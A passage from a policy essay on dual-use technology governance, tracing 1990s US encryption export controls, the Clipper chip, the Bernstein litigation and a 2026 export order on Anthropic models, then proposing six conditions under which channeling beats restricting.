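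The system channeled cryptography in some ways. Banks could get encryption of any strength for their transactions, and American companies could usually get licenses for their own foreign offices. Products that only checked a user's identity, without encrypting messages, moved to the Commerce list. Americans could buy and use any encryption they liked within the United States.

This approach did not suit ordinary office software, because its makers sold through dealers and often did not know their final customers. The government therefore regulated these products by the strength of their encryption. Under a 1992 deal with the software industry, programs using either of two approved encryption methods with 40-bit keys could move to the Commerce list. Diffie and Landau compare this to sorting guns by caliber, which works because hunters do not need artillery. But an encryption system strong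 enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a military secret.

Forty-bit encryption satisfied neither users nor the NSA. In 1992 an ordinary personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month, so the protection was too weak for business plans or personnel files. Yet even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it. The agency's equipment had a fraction of a second to determine whether an intercepted message was worth keeping, and could not spend a month on each one.

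Companies complained as much about unpredictability as about the limit itself. Officials sometimes gave no reason for a refusal because the reason was classified. The National Research Council heard from a company that had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had said approval would be a formality. The government also took two years to write a simple exemption for Americans who traveled abroad with encryption on their laptops.

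### The investigation over PGP

Licensing works best when a company supplies the technology. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. He said he would share it only with other Americans, but copies quickly spread around the world.

US Customs opened a formal investigation in 1993, two months before the government announced its own encryption plan. Jarvis and Martin speculate in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that someone may have encouraged Customs to remove a competitor, but they have no direct evidence. In January 1996 federal prosecutors announced that they would not bring charges, without saying why.

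By then MIT Press had published PGP's full source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The typeface made the code easy to scan back into a working file. The government did not object, presumably because it expected courts to protect a book. Phil Karn, an engineer, exposed the same inconsistency when he asked to export a cryptography textbook and a diskette of the programs printed in it. Officials let him export the book but classed the diskette as a defense article.

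### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the industry an alternative. Companies could freely export strong encryption if they built it around Clipper, a government-designed chip that let police listen in with legal authorization. This was an attempt to channel encryption by giving everyone better protection than 40 bits while keeping the access the government wanted.

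The arrangement was called key escrow, because the government would hold spare keys in reserve. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked for a telephone call:

1. The two phones agree on a fresh 80-bit key for the call.
2. The chip encrypts a copy of that key with a second key, unique to the chip, and sends the result along with the call.
3. Two government agencies each hold half of the chip's unique key.
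4. Police who intercept the call and have legal authority ask both agencies for their halves and combine them.
5. The combined key unlocks the key for the call, and police can then listen.

The system depended on step 2, because police would hear only noise if a caller left out the encrypted copy of the key. The receiving chip therefore would not decrypt a call until it had received a copy that passed a 16-bit check. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that this check was too weak. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 possibilities, so a computer could try meaningless data until the chip accepted it. The caller would then have strong encryption that the government could not unlock.

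Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, argues that the press misrepresented this discovery. In a passage quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), he points out that bypassing the escrow took considerable effort and that Blaze had not questioned the protection Clipper gave its users. Both points are fair, but the flaw still undermined the government's only reason for offering the chip, because the criminals it most wanted to listen in on had the most reason to make the effort.

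Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outsiders could not check it. The database of spare keys would have been a tempting target for spies and thieves. The chip was expensive hardware, and ordinary computers were becoming able to encrypt in software. Criminals also had little reason to buy a product that the government had said it could unlock.

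AT&T was the only company to sell a complete product based on Clipper. It had planned a telephone device with ordinary DES encryption, but switched to Clipper after the government asked it to and promised to buy a large number of the devices. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the devices cost more than $1,000 each, that the government was the only major customer, and that most of the ones it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

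Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the policy and concluded that the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. A company in Frankfurt or Tokyo had no reason to buy American equipment if the American government had a key to its encryption. The explanation is persuasive, but Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials and activists may tell the story in a way that defends their own part in it.

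Thalidomide's buyers accepted burdensome conditions because they could not legally get the drug any other way and because the conditions protected their own children. Clipper's condition, by contrast, mainly served the police, and a buyer who disliked it could download PGP for free.

### How the controls ended

The National Research Council published its study in the summer of 1996. Many of the committee's 16 members were former government officials and 13 had security clearances, so the government's critics expected the committee to support the existing policy. Instead, it recommended that the government promote widespread use of cryptography, while respecting the legitimate needs of police and intelligence agencies where good security allowed. Tech Monitor reported that the committee wanted to let companies easily export 56-bit DES, with the limit rising periodically as technology improved.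 The committee also advised against an aggressive push for key escrow.

The administration retreated in stages:

- In November 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The staff moved too, so many people expected little to change.
- During 1997 and 1998 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery," a new name for key escrow. In September 1998 the government dropped that condition.
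- In September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer be a major factor in export decisions. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000.
- In July 2000 the government removed license requirements for sales to the European Union and several other allies, after the EU had freed trade in encryption among the same group of countries.

Under the January 2000 rules, companies could export mass-market products after a single government review lasting about 30 days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for protecting large communications networks. The rules thus channeled encryption by customer and purpose, and focused control on the networks that interested the NSA most.

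The government was under several pressures to relax the controls. Online commerce needed encryption, and Congress was close to passing a bill that would have relaxed them anyway. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau add that loose groups of programmers around the world were now writing important software together, so the government often had no single manufacturer to regulate. The military also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from making it secure enough.

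### What the courts held in the Bernstein case

People often credit a lawsuit with ending the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licensing rules violated his First Amendment right to free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes the rest of the case.

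In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel of the federal district court in Northern California was the first judge to rule that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules and barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein. She then suspended her order while the government appealed.

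On 6 May 1999 a divided panel of three appeals judges upheld her decision. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel held that the controls violated the First Amendment as applied to source code. But on 30 September the full court voted to have a larger group of judges rehear the case, and its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion.

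The rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that even the new rules were too burdensome, but in 2003 she ruled against him because he no longer had standing, the personal stake in a dispute that a plaintiff needs.

Bernstein produced no lasting appeals ruling against the export controls. In April 2000, another appeals court held in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. A free-speech claim for model weights therefore has less precedent behind it than popular accounts of Bernstein suggest.

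The litigation still mattered politically. Gore announced the retreat four months after the panel's ruling and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court decision that might have struck down its controls on source code.

### What the controls cost

The most obvious complaint about the controls was that foreign companies were taking business from American ones. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. In earlier results presented to the National Research Council's committee, it had found 450 products available from foreign countries.

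These counts probably exaggerated the competition. At the time, the firm had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products, including a British one that accepted a one-character key. In a separate study, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption. Much American encryption was also poor, but American companies had stronger reputations and could build it into word processors and databases that people already wanted.

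Estimates of lost sales varied widely. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993. That year, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. Another industry group projected that by 2000 the controls could endanger $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of computer systems with encryption.

The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, because foreign customers rarely explain why they reject an American product, and someone who buys a spreadsheet program with encryption is mostly paying for the spreadsheet. It estimated the market at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year and expected it to grow quickly. That was a substantial cost, but too small to ruin an industry that supplied more than half the world's information technology.

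The damage to security may have been worse. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so they often sold Americans the weak one as well. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in American shops and a weak 40-bit version over the internet, and far more Americans used the 40-bit version because downloading was more convenient. In China, intruders copied files from an American company's customer support office, where the export rules had made it hard to install encryption because a Chinese company owned the site.

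Some of the weakness outlasted the policy by many years. In the 1990s, web software included weak "export-grade" modes so that it could communicate with foreign versions, and many developers left those modes in place after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attacks called FREAK and Logjam could make modern browsers and websites use them. They found that about 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws discovered in 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organizations use in many countries.

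He also lists lost trust among the costs. The early agreement between the NSA and researchers broke down as companies came to feel that officials were making decisions without them, and the two sides entered later disputes over encryption already suspicious of each other.

### What the controls achieved

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline. They wanted export controls to delay that decline, and they wanted to use license applications to learn about new products and influence their design.

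By that standard the controls had some success. The committee concluded that they had significantly slowed the worldwide use of cryptography. American products dominated the market, the controls limited their sale abroad, and few foreign companies offered good substitutes. Most people want encryption that comes with software they already use and will not look for a separate program. The government could therefore slow the spread of encryption by restricting a few large companies, even though the mathematics was public and PGP was free.

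The size of the delay is uncertain. Americans faced no legal limit on encryption at home and did not use it much either, so indifference must explain part of the slow adoption abroad. The committee thought both indifference and the controls contributed. Diffie and Landau strongly opposed the controls but write that the policy "succeeded for forty of those years." Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and worked for a computer company that wanted to export, so he had little reason to credit the government with success.

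The delay was least effective against the most important targets. Major powers built their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and determined criminals and terrorists could download what they needed. The NSA gained mostly from the far larger number of governments, companies and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their computers. The public cannot judge how valuable that intelligence was, because the results are classified. The harm to businesses and users is easier to see, which may make the policy look somewhat worse than it was.

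Liberalization does not seem to have caused the disaster that some officials feared. After the September 2001 attacks, a senator proposed new controls on encryption but found no support and soon dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau report no evidence that encryption contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks.

### Computer speeds and intrusion software

The United States also controlled exports of fast computers, which can help a country design weapons and break codes. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. In the early 1990s a machine above 195 counted as a supercomputer, and in 1994 the government raised that threshold to 1,500. Under a new system announced in 1995, civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China could get computers rated up to 7,000 without a license. The limit reached 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year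 later.

The government had little choice but to keep raising the limits, because ordinary computers kept overtaking them. In 1999 Apple boasted in an advertisement that the rules treated its new desktop computer as a weapon. Buyers could also link many permitted machines to do the work of a forbidden one, which is why Congress's audit office called the system ineffective in December 2000. Frequent revisions kept the rules from blocking trade in ordinary office equipment, but they also let foreigners freely buy increasingly capable computers. The controls therefore preserved an American lead for a time but did not keep any particular capability out of reach.

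A later control failed because of its wording. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list, largely to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. Security researchers use similar techniques to test systems and demonstrate flaws. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, recalls in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the language was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

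A defender who finds a serious flaw may need to send the details to a foreign software company within hours, and waiting for a license could leave millions of computers exposed. When the US government proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, the security industry objected strongly, and officials withdrew it for revision. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the language. In December 2017 the member countries added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Many of the people who understood these tools best worked in the industry and could have spotted the problem in a draft.

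### Does this history doom export controls on AI models?

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over security concerns. Critics immediately recalled the fight over encryption. In the 1990s protesters had printed encryption code on T-shirts to mock its classification as a munition, and Moussouris joked about making new shirts printed with a request to fix a piece of code.

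Some argue that controls on AI can be expected to fail for the same reasons encryption controls did. In their view, encryption controls failed because the same capability was available abroad, copies crossed borders easily, and the rules hurt honest users more than enemies. They add that AI models are also software, that foreign developers are close behind, and that defenders need the models to find and fix flaws.

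The comparison between encryption and AI is weakest on copying. The government could not take PGP back once it was on the internet, but the provider of a hosted model can still cut off its users. A sponsored post published by ISACA, an IT professional association, draws the parallel with encryption but acknowledges this difference. The older dispute was about whether a technology could leave the country, whereas a government can now get a provider to withdraw access to a hosted model in a single evening. The comparison with PGP is much closer for open-weight models.

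Export controls also work better when the technology is hard to reproduce. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP from published research. Training a frontier model takes a large organization and a lot of computing power, so fewer foreign groups can replace what an export control withholds. This advantage shrinks as training methods improve, much as faster computers weakened the 1990s export limits on computer speed.

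More than 100 security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the 2026 order, arguing that substitutes for the restricted models already existed. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* reports their claim that the restricted models were good, but "not uniquely good," at finding and exploiting software flaws. They said other American models and Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model, offered similar capabilities. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match the restricted ones within months.

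If she was right, a control on one company's models could cause only a short delay, compared with years for encryption. But claims about foreign substitutes deserve careful examination, because in 1996 a long list of products concealed large differences in quality. Moussouris also believed she was the only outside expert who had read the research that prompted the order, so most of the signatories were probably judging the order without having seen the evidence.

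Encryption and AI also differ in their benefits and harms. Encryption mainly protects information, and it is dangerous because it also protects criminals and hostile governments. This made it easier for the National Research Council to conclude that wider use would do more good than harm. Withholding a model that finds software flaws could prevent more direct harm, such as a break-in to a hospital's network, but it could also do more damage to defense. Moussouris argues that developers cannot remove that ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs. The intrusion-software rules show how easily a control on attack tools can also restrict defenders.

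The clearest similarity is that both policies harmed people they were not aimed at. Export limits on encryption left many Americans with weak browsers. The 2026 order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The government withdrew the order less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile. Thirty years earlier, encryption exporters had similarly complained that they could not tell which products officials would approve.

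Vermeer advises caution about using the encryption controls as a model for governing AI, and their history supports him, though it does not show that every export control on AI must fail. The encryption controls worked for a time because most users relied on a few American suppliers, and a government may have even more leverage over a few providers of hosted models. That leverage is useful only while those models can do something important that other models cannot. Once anyone can download a comparable model, an export control will mostly burden the people who obey it, as the encryption rules did by 1999.

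## Under what conditions does channeling work better than restricting?

Thalidomide first went on sale in American pharmacies in 1998, and over the next six years its maker confirmed only a handful of pregnancies among users. Opioids sold under the same drug laws caused an epidemic. Regulators channeled both drugs, so that choice cannot explain why one regime worked and the other failed. The historical cases suggest six conditions that better explain these outcomes. Channeling tends to work better than restricting when most of them hold, especially when supervisors can detect violations and producers earn more by complying than by cheating.

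### Six conditions

Each condition comes with a test that someone could apply before knowing how a regime turned out.

1. Supervisors can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Two inspectors who separately examine the same order, site or experiment should usually reach the same verdict.
2. A chokepoint exists and lasts. Nearly all users have to pass through it, and finding a way around it would take them longer than the rule needs to last.
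3. Someone detects violations. The supervisor learns of a serious breach while there is still time to limit the harm, and can identify who committed it.
4. A capable body supervises. It has the expertise and legal power to refuse permission, and has shown that it will use that power against an influential company or government.
5. Producers gain from complying. After penalties and lost customers, a company that follows the rules does better than one that evades them. Under a treaty, the producer may be a government.
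6. People can correct errors before they become catastrophic. Noticing a mistake and changing the rule takes less time than the harm takes to become irreversible.

Other researchers have drawn partly similar lessons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports. Its lessons include strong verification, incentives to take part, effective enforcement and ways to adapt as technology changes. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains why incentives matter. Self-governance below the national level reduces some risks, but it is not enough when the reward for a harmful act outweighs the disapproval it provokes.

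Chokepoints also weaken over time. High-precision, computer-controlled machine tools were once rare enough for governments to control. In the preface to the volume by Harris and colleagues, Robert Rosner observed in 2016 that a well-funded terrorist group could now obtain a complete workshop of them.

### How the cases compare

A question mark in the table shows that the evidence for an entry is weak or that informed people could reasonably disagree with it.

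| Regime | Uses distinct | Lasting chokepoint | Violations detected | Capable body | Producers gain | Errors correctable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power under the NPT | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No? | Mostly worked |
| Chemicals under the 1993 convention | Partly | Partly | Yes? | Partly | Yes? | Partly | Mostly worked |
| Biology under the 1972 convention | No | No | No | No | No? | No? | Failed to stop the Soviet program |
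| Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Worked? |
| Thalidomide in the US, from 1998 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| Opioids in the US, 1995–2012 | Partly | Yes | No | No? | No | No | Failed |
| Encryption with the Clipper chip | No | No | No | No? | No | No? | Failed |

In all three failures, supervisors missed violations and complying brought no benefit. The other conditions match the results less closely. Channeling failed for opioids even though they passed through licensed factories and pharmacies, so a chokepoint alone was not enough. Channeling worked fairly well for nuclear power even though an enrichment plant can supply either a reactor or a bomb. The entries for recombinant DNA are uncertain because the danger turned out to be slight, so nobody really tested the system.

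Some of the conditions help a ban as much as they help channeling, because a ban also needs a chokepoint and a way to detect violations. Once people could download PGP for free, the government could neither keep strong encryption from foreigners nor persuade them to buy Clipper. Evidence that channeling will fail therefore does not by itself justify restricting.

Restricting has an advantage when there is a chokepoint and supervisors can detect violations but can't reliably judge purposes, or when one mistake could be catastrophic. An inspector enforcing a total ban only has to find the forbidden thing, while a conditional rule also requires working out what it is for.

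### Inspection and secrecy

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) studied the problem of judging purpose across all modern weapons technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, they argue that nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so it is more helpful to ask how those uses are related than whether both exist. They measure this relationship in two ways.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on its cost. Inspectors have to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and wide use of the technology means each inspection exposes more secrets that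 have nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none, as with warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements need intrusive inspection, which governments can tolerate, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" for agreements, as with cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites after 1970 |

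Missiles show how the first measure can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

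By the 1980s, armed forces and businesses both depended on satellites, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration identified two obstacles to a ban: many ordinary spacecraft could serve as weapons, and inspecting them would reveal too much.

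Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes, since several changed category. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Only one of the five technologies in the dead zone led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

A score with no contrary cases is somewhat suspect, because the same researchers classified the technologies and judged the results. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary lists no attempt to limit them. The theory also concerns treaties between rival governments, whereas a national regulator can demand records from a company that would never admit a foreign inspector.

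Still, the study improves the test for detection by asking whether those who would have to allow the necessary inspections would accept them, since a violation may be detectable in principle but not in practice if they refuse. The United States argued against inspections under the biological convention partly because they could expose trade secrets, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the chemical convention.

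Rules can sometimes distinguish permitted from prohibited uses when the technology itself does not. A thalidomide capsule looks the same whoever takes it, but selling one to an unregistered patient is clearly a violation. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they suggest managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities. They concede that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

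### Scoring technologies by their characteristics

Vermeer makes a simpler comparison of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, based on whether each one posed serious security or safety risks, was dual-use, was hard for newcomers to develop, and involved physical assets that someone could control. Nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Vermeer judges that the early Internet posed no serious risk, and it became easier for newcomers to enter over time.

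The most useful comparison is between encryption and genetic engineering. Both were risky and fairly easy to take up, but genetic engineering involved cell cultures and human subjects, which laboratories already handled under strict rules, while encryption was mostly mathematics and software. This contrast fits the idea that a chokepoint matters more than the difficulty of the science.

Vermeer marks genetic engineering as not dual-use, because the comparison covers policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons separately. This entry is debatable, since genetic engineering would count as dual-use under the broader meaning of the term.

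Vermeer also gives shared norms more weight than they have in the six conditions. Researchers in 1975 largely agreed about the risks of recombinant DNA, but scientists later disagreed about the ethics of editing embryos, which weakened governance. Agreement surely helps, but it may partly result from the other conditions, since biologists found it easier to support rules that let most of their work continue.

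A technology that poses little risk may not need much restricting or channeling. The US government paid for early Internet research and then deliberately handed control to private organizations. That encouraged innovation but made problems harder to correct later. For example, the engineers' standards body refused when the government asked it to change Internet protocols to give the government lawful access to communications.

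In his 2012 book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*, the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker used a more detailed scoring system to assess 14 emerging technologies in biology and chemistry. Contributors rated the risk of misuse by how accessible a technology was, how easy it was to misuse, how much harm misuse could cause, and how soon. They rated "governability" by the technology's maturity, the number of scientific fields it combined, whether it consisted of hardware or information, how fast it was advancing, and how far it had spread. Only miniature chemical reactors scored high on both risk and governability.

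Michael Moodie reviewed the book in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. He found the case studies strong but asked whether an equally expert group would have given the same scores. The same question applies to any table like this, including the one above. Moodie also objected that the system assumed someone would want to misuse each technology. One of the book's own chapters describes how a British insecticide became a nerve agent only because a network of officials and companies worked to make it one.

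### Technologies that governments gave up

The case for restricting looks stronger when we count the technologies that were abandoned. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many that looked promising or even inevitable at the time. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust." Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

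Many of these decisions had little to do with wise regulation. A Soviet committee stopped an early computer network. For centuries English investors avoided mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle, but finds a few cases in which treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk were decisive.

In the past, restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff, and yielded no profitable products along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

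Emery-Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic about restraint among rivals. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The two accounts are compatible, because a country that already had hydrogen bombs and missiles lost very little by leaving Teller's giant bomb unbuilt. Restricting therefore seems to work better when commercial demand is weak and there is an acceptable alternative. Heritable genome editing has such an alternative, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

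### A constructed break-even example

The choice between restricting and channeling depends on the size of the danger, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that, without any control, a technology would bring benefits of 100 and harm of *H*, measured in the same units. Restricting it keeps 20 percent of the benefit and allows 30 percent of the harm, while channeling it keeps 80 percent of the benefit and allows 50 percent of the harm.

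*net value of restricting = 20 − 0.30H*

*net value of channeling = 80 − 0.50H*

The two policies are equal when 0.20*H* = 60, or *H* = 300. Channeling is better below that level and restricting above it. At *H* = 300, both policies produce a net loss of 70, compared with 200 if nobody controls the technology. Channeling makes the technology worth having only if *H* is below 160.

Now suppose restricting lets through 45 percent of the harm, more than expected, perhaps because smugglers or foreign suppliers replace some of the missing supply. The gap between the two policies then shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, and the break-even level rises to 60 ÷ 0.05, or 1,200. If both policies let through the same share of the harm, no amount of danger would justify restricting.

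In this example, the extra harm that a ban would prevent matters as much as how dangerous the technology is, though people who argue for a ban often concentrate on the danger. A fairly modest change in leakage moved the break-even point fourfold, and regulators rarely know leakage that precisely.

The example leaves out irreversibility, which may be the most important consideration. A certain harm of 300 and a 1 percent chance of a harm of 30,000 have the same expected value. But a government can respond to many ordinary harms by tightening its rules, while after a pandemic or a nuclear war it may be too late to correct the mistake. A cautious government would therefore restrict a technology that risks irreversible harm at a lower expected harm than one whose harms it could correct.

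The example also treats benefit and harm as separate, although a vaccine or a security tool does good by reducing harm. It ignores who gains and who suffers, as well as the cost of enforcement. And it allows only one decision, whereas governments can start with strict rules and loosen them later. They usually can't do the reverse once copies of a technology have spread.

### When it pays to wait

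*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly to adopt a technology whose dangers are still unknown. In the model, each sector of the economy can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming.

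In a simple version, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should introduce the new technology in a sector when:

*N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]*

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the sector's output with the new technology (*N*) minus its output with the old one (*O*). The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that a disaster will ever happen (*μ*), the yearly rate at which it would arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector would be stuck (*η*), and the long-run cost of being stuck. In the brackets, *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and the two *g* terms are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

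In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, a 50 percent chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 percent and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

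The result that a better technology should spread more slowly holds only when potential damages are large. In that case, faster growth also makes a future disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. When potential damages are small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The ideal remedy is a tax that differs by sector. If that is impractical, a government can leave low-risk sectors free to use the technology and keep it out of high-risk ones until a set date. Even in a model that supports caution, the practical policy therefore combines open use with temporary restriction.

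The estimates of 40 and 60 years are too sensitive to the assumed growth rate to be read as forecasts. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so the value of a technology's future output becomes infinite if its growth rate reaches 4 percent, and 3.8 percent is close to that. Raising the growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent makes permanent damage count about seven times as heavily. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that such values are hugely uncertain. They also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, which is what channeling tries to do.

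The most serious objection is that the model assumes time alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms through real use. Under that assumption, delay postpones the discovery of harms as well as the benefit.

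Suppose, for example, that a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 30 percent chance of also causing damage of 4 in each. Its expected value in the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a regulator who considered only that period would refuse it. But if wide use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it if it is, there is a 70 percent chance of gaining another 1 in the second period. Ignoring discounting, the total expected value is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the trial is worth the risk.

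This argument depends on being able to withdraw the technology. If adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic regulator should usually slow adoption to learn more. A moderately pessimistic regulator may still want some early use, because otherwise it would never learn enough to change its mind.

Testing before release can answer some questions about a technology's safety but not others. Contained experiments were enough to show that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. OxyContin's pre-approval trials, however, did not reveal how doctors and patients would respond to years of aggressive marketing. Gans expects laboratory testing to be least informative when a product changes people's behavior.

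Still, learning from a technology's use helps only if someone acts on what is learned. In Gans's model, the planner withdraws a harmful technology at once, but the DEA was still raising opioid quotas while deaths increased. A regulator with that record has less reason to allow public use of a dangerous technology in order to learn from it.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The best-known cases are a biased sample. Thalidomide became famous because it injured thousands of children, and encryption because engineers fought the government over it. Vermeer chose four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Licensing systems that work quietly attract less attention, as do the abandoned technologies that Maas describes.

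Vaynman and Volpe handle this problem better by setting a rule for inclusion and checking their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. But their rule covers only weapons and their delivery vehicles, so it leaves out cryptography, which may be the case most like AI software.

There are also too few cases to separate the effects of the six conditions. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has only seven cases. Anyone filling in the table already knows the outcomes, and may judge a regulator capable because its regime succeeded. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a proposed regime than for predicting that it will work.

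Most outcomes had several causes. The missile agreements of the 1970s followed the Cuban missile crisis, the arrival of rough parity between the superpowers, and improvements in spy satellites. In response, Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence attributed the greater clarity about Soviet rockets to physical differences between the rockets. The estimate is good evidence that the differences mattered, but it can't show that an agreement would have been impossible without them.

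Finally, several regimes switched from restricting to channeling. Nuclear policy went from secrecy to assistance, recombinant DNA from a pause to supervised research, and thalidomide in the United States from exclusion to controlled sale. Governments often loosen their rules after learning that a danger is manageable, so channeling tends to be used in easier conditions and looks more effective than it is. The earlier restriction may also have helped channeling succeed. American doctors and patients probably took thalidomide's rules seriously in 1998 partly because they knew why the FDA had kept it off the market.

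## Can harmful and beneficial uses of a general-purpose model be separated?

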